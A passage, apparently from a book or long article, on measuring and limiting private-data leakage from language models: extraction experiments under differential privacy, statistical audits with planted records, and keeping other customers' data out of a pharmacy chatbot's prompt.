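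With ordinary training, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B revealed at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times. Gemma 3 1B reached that level at 50 repetitions, and VaultGemma never reached it. Clipping without noise delayed the leaks in some models but didn't reliably prevent them. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$, no model revealed any secret, even after 50 repetitions.

The last result is encouraging, but the formal guarantee doesn't explain it. The guarantee protects single training examples, and for 50 copies the factor would be $e^{250}$, which is too large to rule anything out. The evidence about secrets repeated 50 times is therefore purely experimental. The attacks recovered none of the 80 random secrets tested, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the recovery rate for secrets of that kind under the same attacks.

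### Audits with planted records

A mistake in the software can invalidate a differential privacy guarantee, so testers check it with planted records. Suppose a tester trains 1,000 small models with a planted record and 1,000 without it, then tries to tell from each model whether the record was there. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models with the record that the tester identifies correctly, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the others that the tester gets wrong. By the definition of differential privacy, TPR is at most $e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$, so

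$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If the tester says "present" for 200 of the models with the record and 10 of those without, the TPR is 20% and the FPR is 1%, which suggests that $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.0. To allow for chance, the tester uses a lower confidence bound for the TPR, 17.6%, and an upper one for the FPR, 1.83%. With 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.26. If the developer had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 1, this result would be strong evidence of an error in the training software or the proof.

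Training thousands of large language models is too expensive, so Panda and colleagues used a method that needs only one training run. It adds a random half of a large set of records to the training data and accounts for all the records sharing one model.

A low audited value doesn't prove privacy, because the audit gives only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. A better attack might raise that bound, but the number of trials limits how high it can go. Even if the tester identified all 2,000 models correctly, the 95% lower bound would be only 5.6, although the true $\varepsilon$ could be infinite.

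An audit's result depends heavily on which records are planted. Developers had often used random tokens, which a model may not learn easily. Panda and colleagues instead added a single token to ordinary text where it was rare or unexpected. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B after training without differential privacy. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best new records had a true-positive rate of 49.6%, compared with 4.2% for the older kind. Ignoring sampling error, the older records would give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of only 1.4, even though this model had no privacy guarantee. For a model trained with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 4$, the new audit gave a lower bound of about 1, so the true value could be anywhere between about 1 and 4.

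In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write unusual but plausible emails and planted 3,000 of them in the data for fine-tuning Gemma 3. In one experiment they added so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. They considered leakage worrying if an attack could identify 75% of the planted records with a false-positive rate of 25%. The new emails revealed leakage above that level, but five older kinds of record, including random tokens, real emails and templates filled with personal details, did not, so an audit using any one of those five would have passed the model. They call a low result "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for privacy.

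They also tested whether a company can protect its data by releasing only artificial text written by the fine-tuned model. After training a second model on 100,000 such emails, they could still detect many of the planted records and reconstruct parts of some, though this was harder than attacking the first model directly. If the company had fine-tuned the first model with differential privacy, the same guarantee would have covered the artificial emails, because generating them is a way of querying the model.

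Outsiders usually can't plant records in a company's training data, so Rossi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, propose using random strings that are already there, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. A tester can generate as many new strings in the same format as needed to serve as well-matched controls, without retraining the model.

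Noor and colleagues found that strong membership scores didn't reliably identify the individual secrets a model would reveal, so a score doesn't forecast what an attacker can recover. An audit can therefore show worrying leakage in a model that passes every extraction test, and both results can be correct.

### Secrets in the context

Differentially private training doesn't protect Anna's current prescriptions, because the pharmacy's software adds them to the prompt after training, and the model can repeat private records from its prompt.

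To test this, the pharmacy could draw 300 prompts from its log, put a different random code in each context, and check whether the response reveals it. If no response does, the test bounds the leak rate for ordinary customers at 1%, but not for someone trying to get the code. In the password experiments in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, leaks were rare under mild attacks and very common under a strong one. The grader also has to look for more than the exact text, because "she takes something for her thyroid" discloses a prescription without naming the drug.

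Differential privacy can protect some information in the prompt. *SnapAudit* (2025) audits private in-context learning, where a system learns from examples in its prompt and limits what its answers reveal about them. If the system uses the private examples again for each answer, the privacy losses add up, so later queries do weaken this guarantee. This method also wouldn't suit Anna's prescriptions, because the chatbot has to use the exact details to answer her.

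A simpler protection is to keep other people's data out of the context. If the software looks up only the prescriptions of the customer who has logged in, no prompt can make the chatbot copy another customer's prescriptions from its context. An ordinary program enforces that rule, so the pharmacy can prove that it holds for every prompt, as it could with the table of maximum doses. The proof would no longer apply if the pharmacy let the chatbot search the whole database for any name a customer typed.
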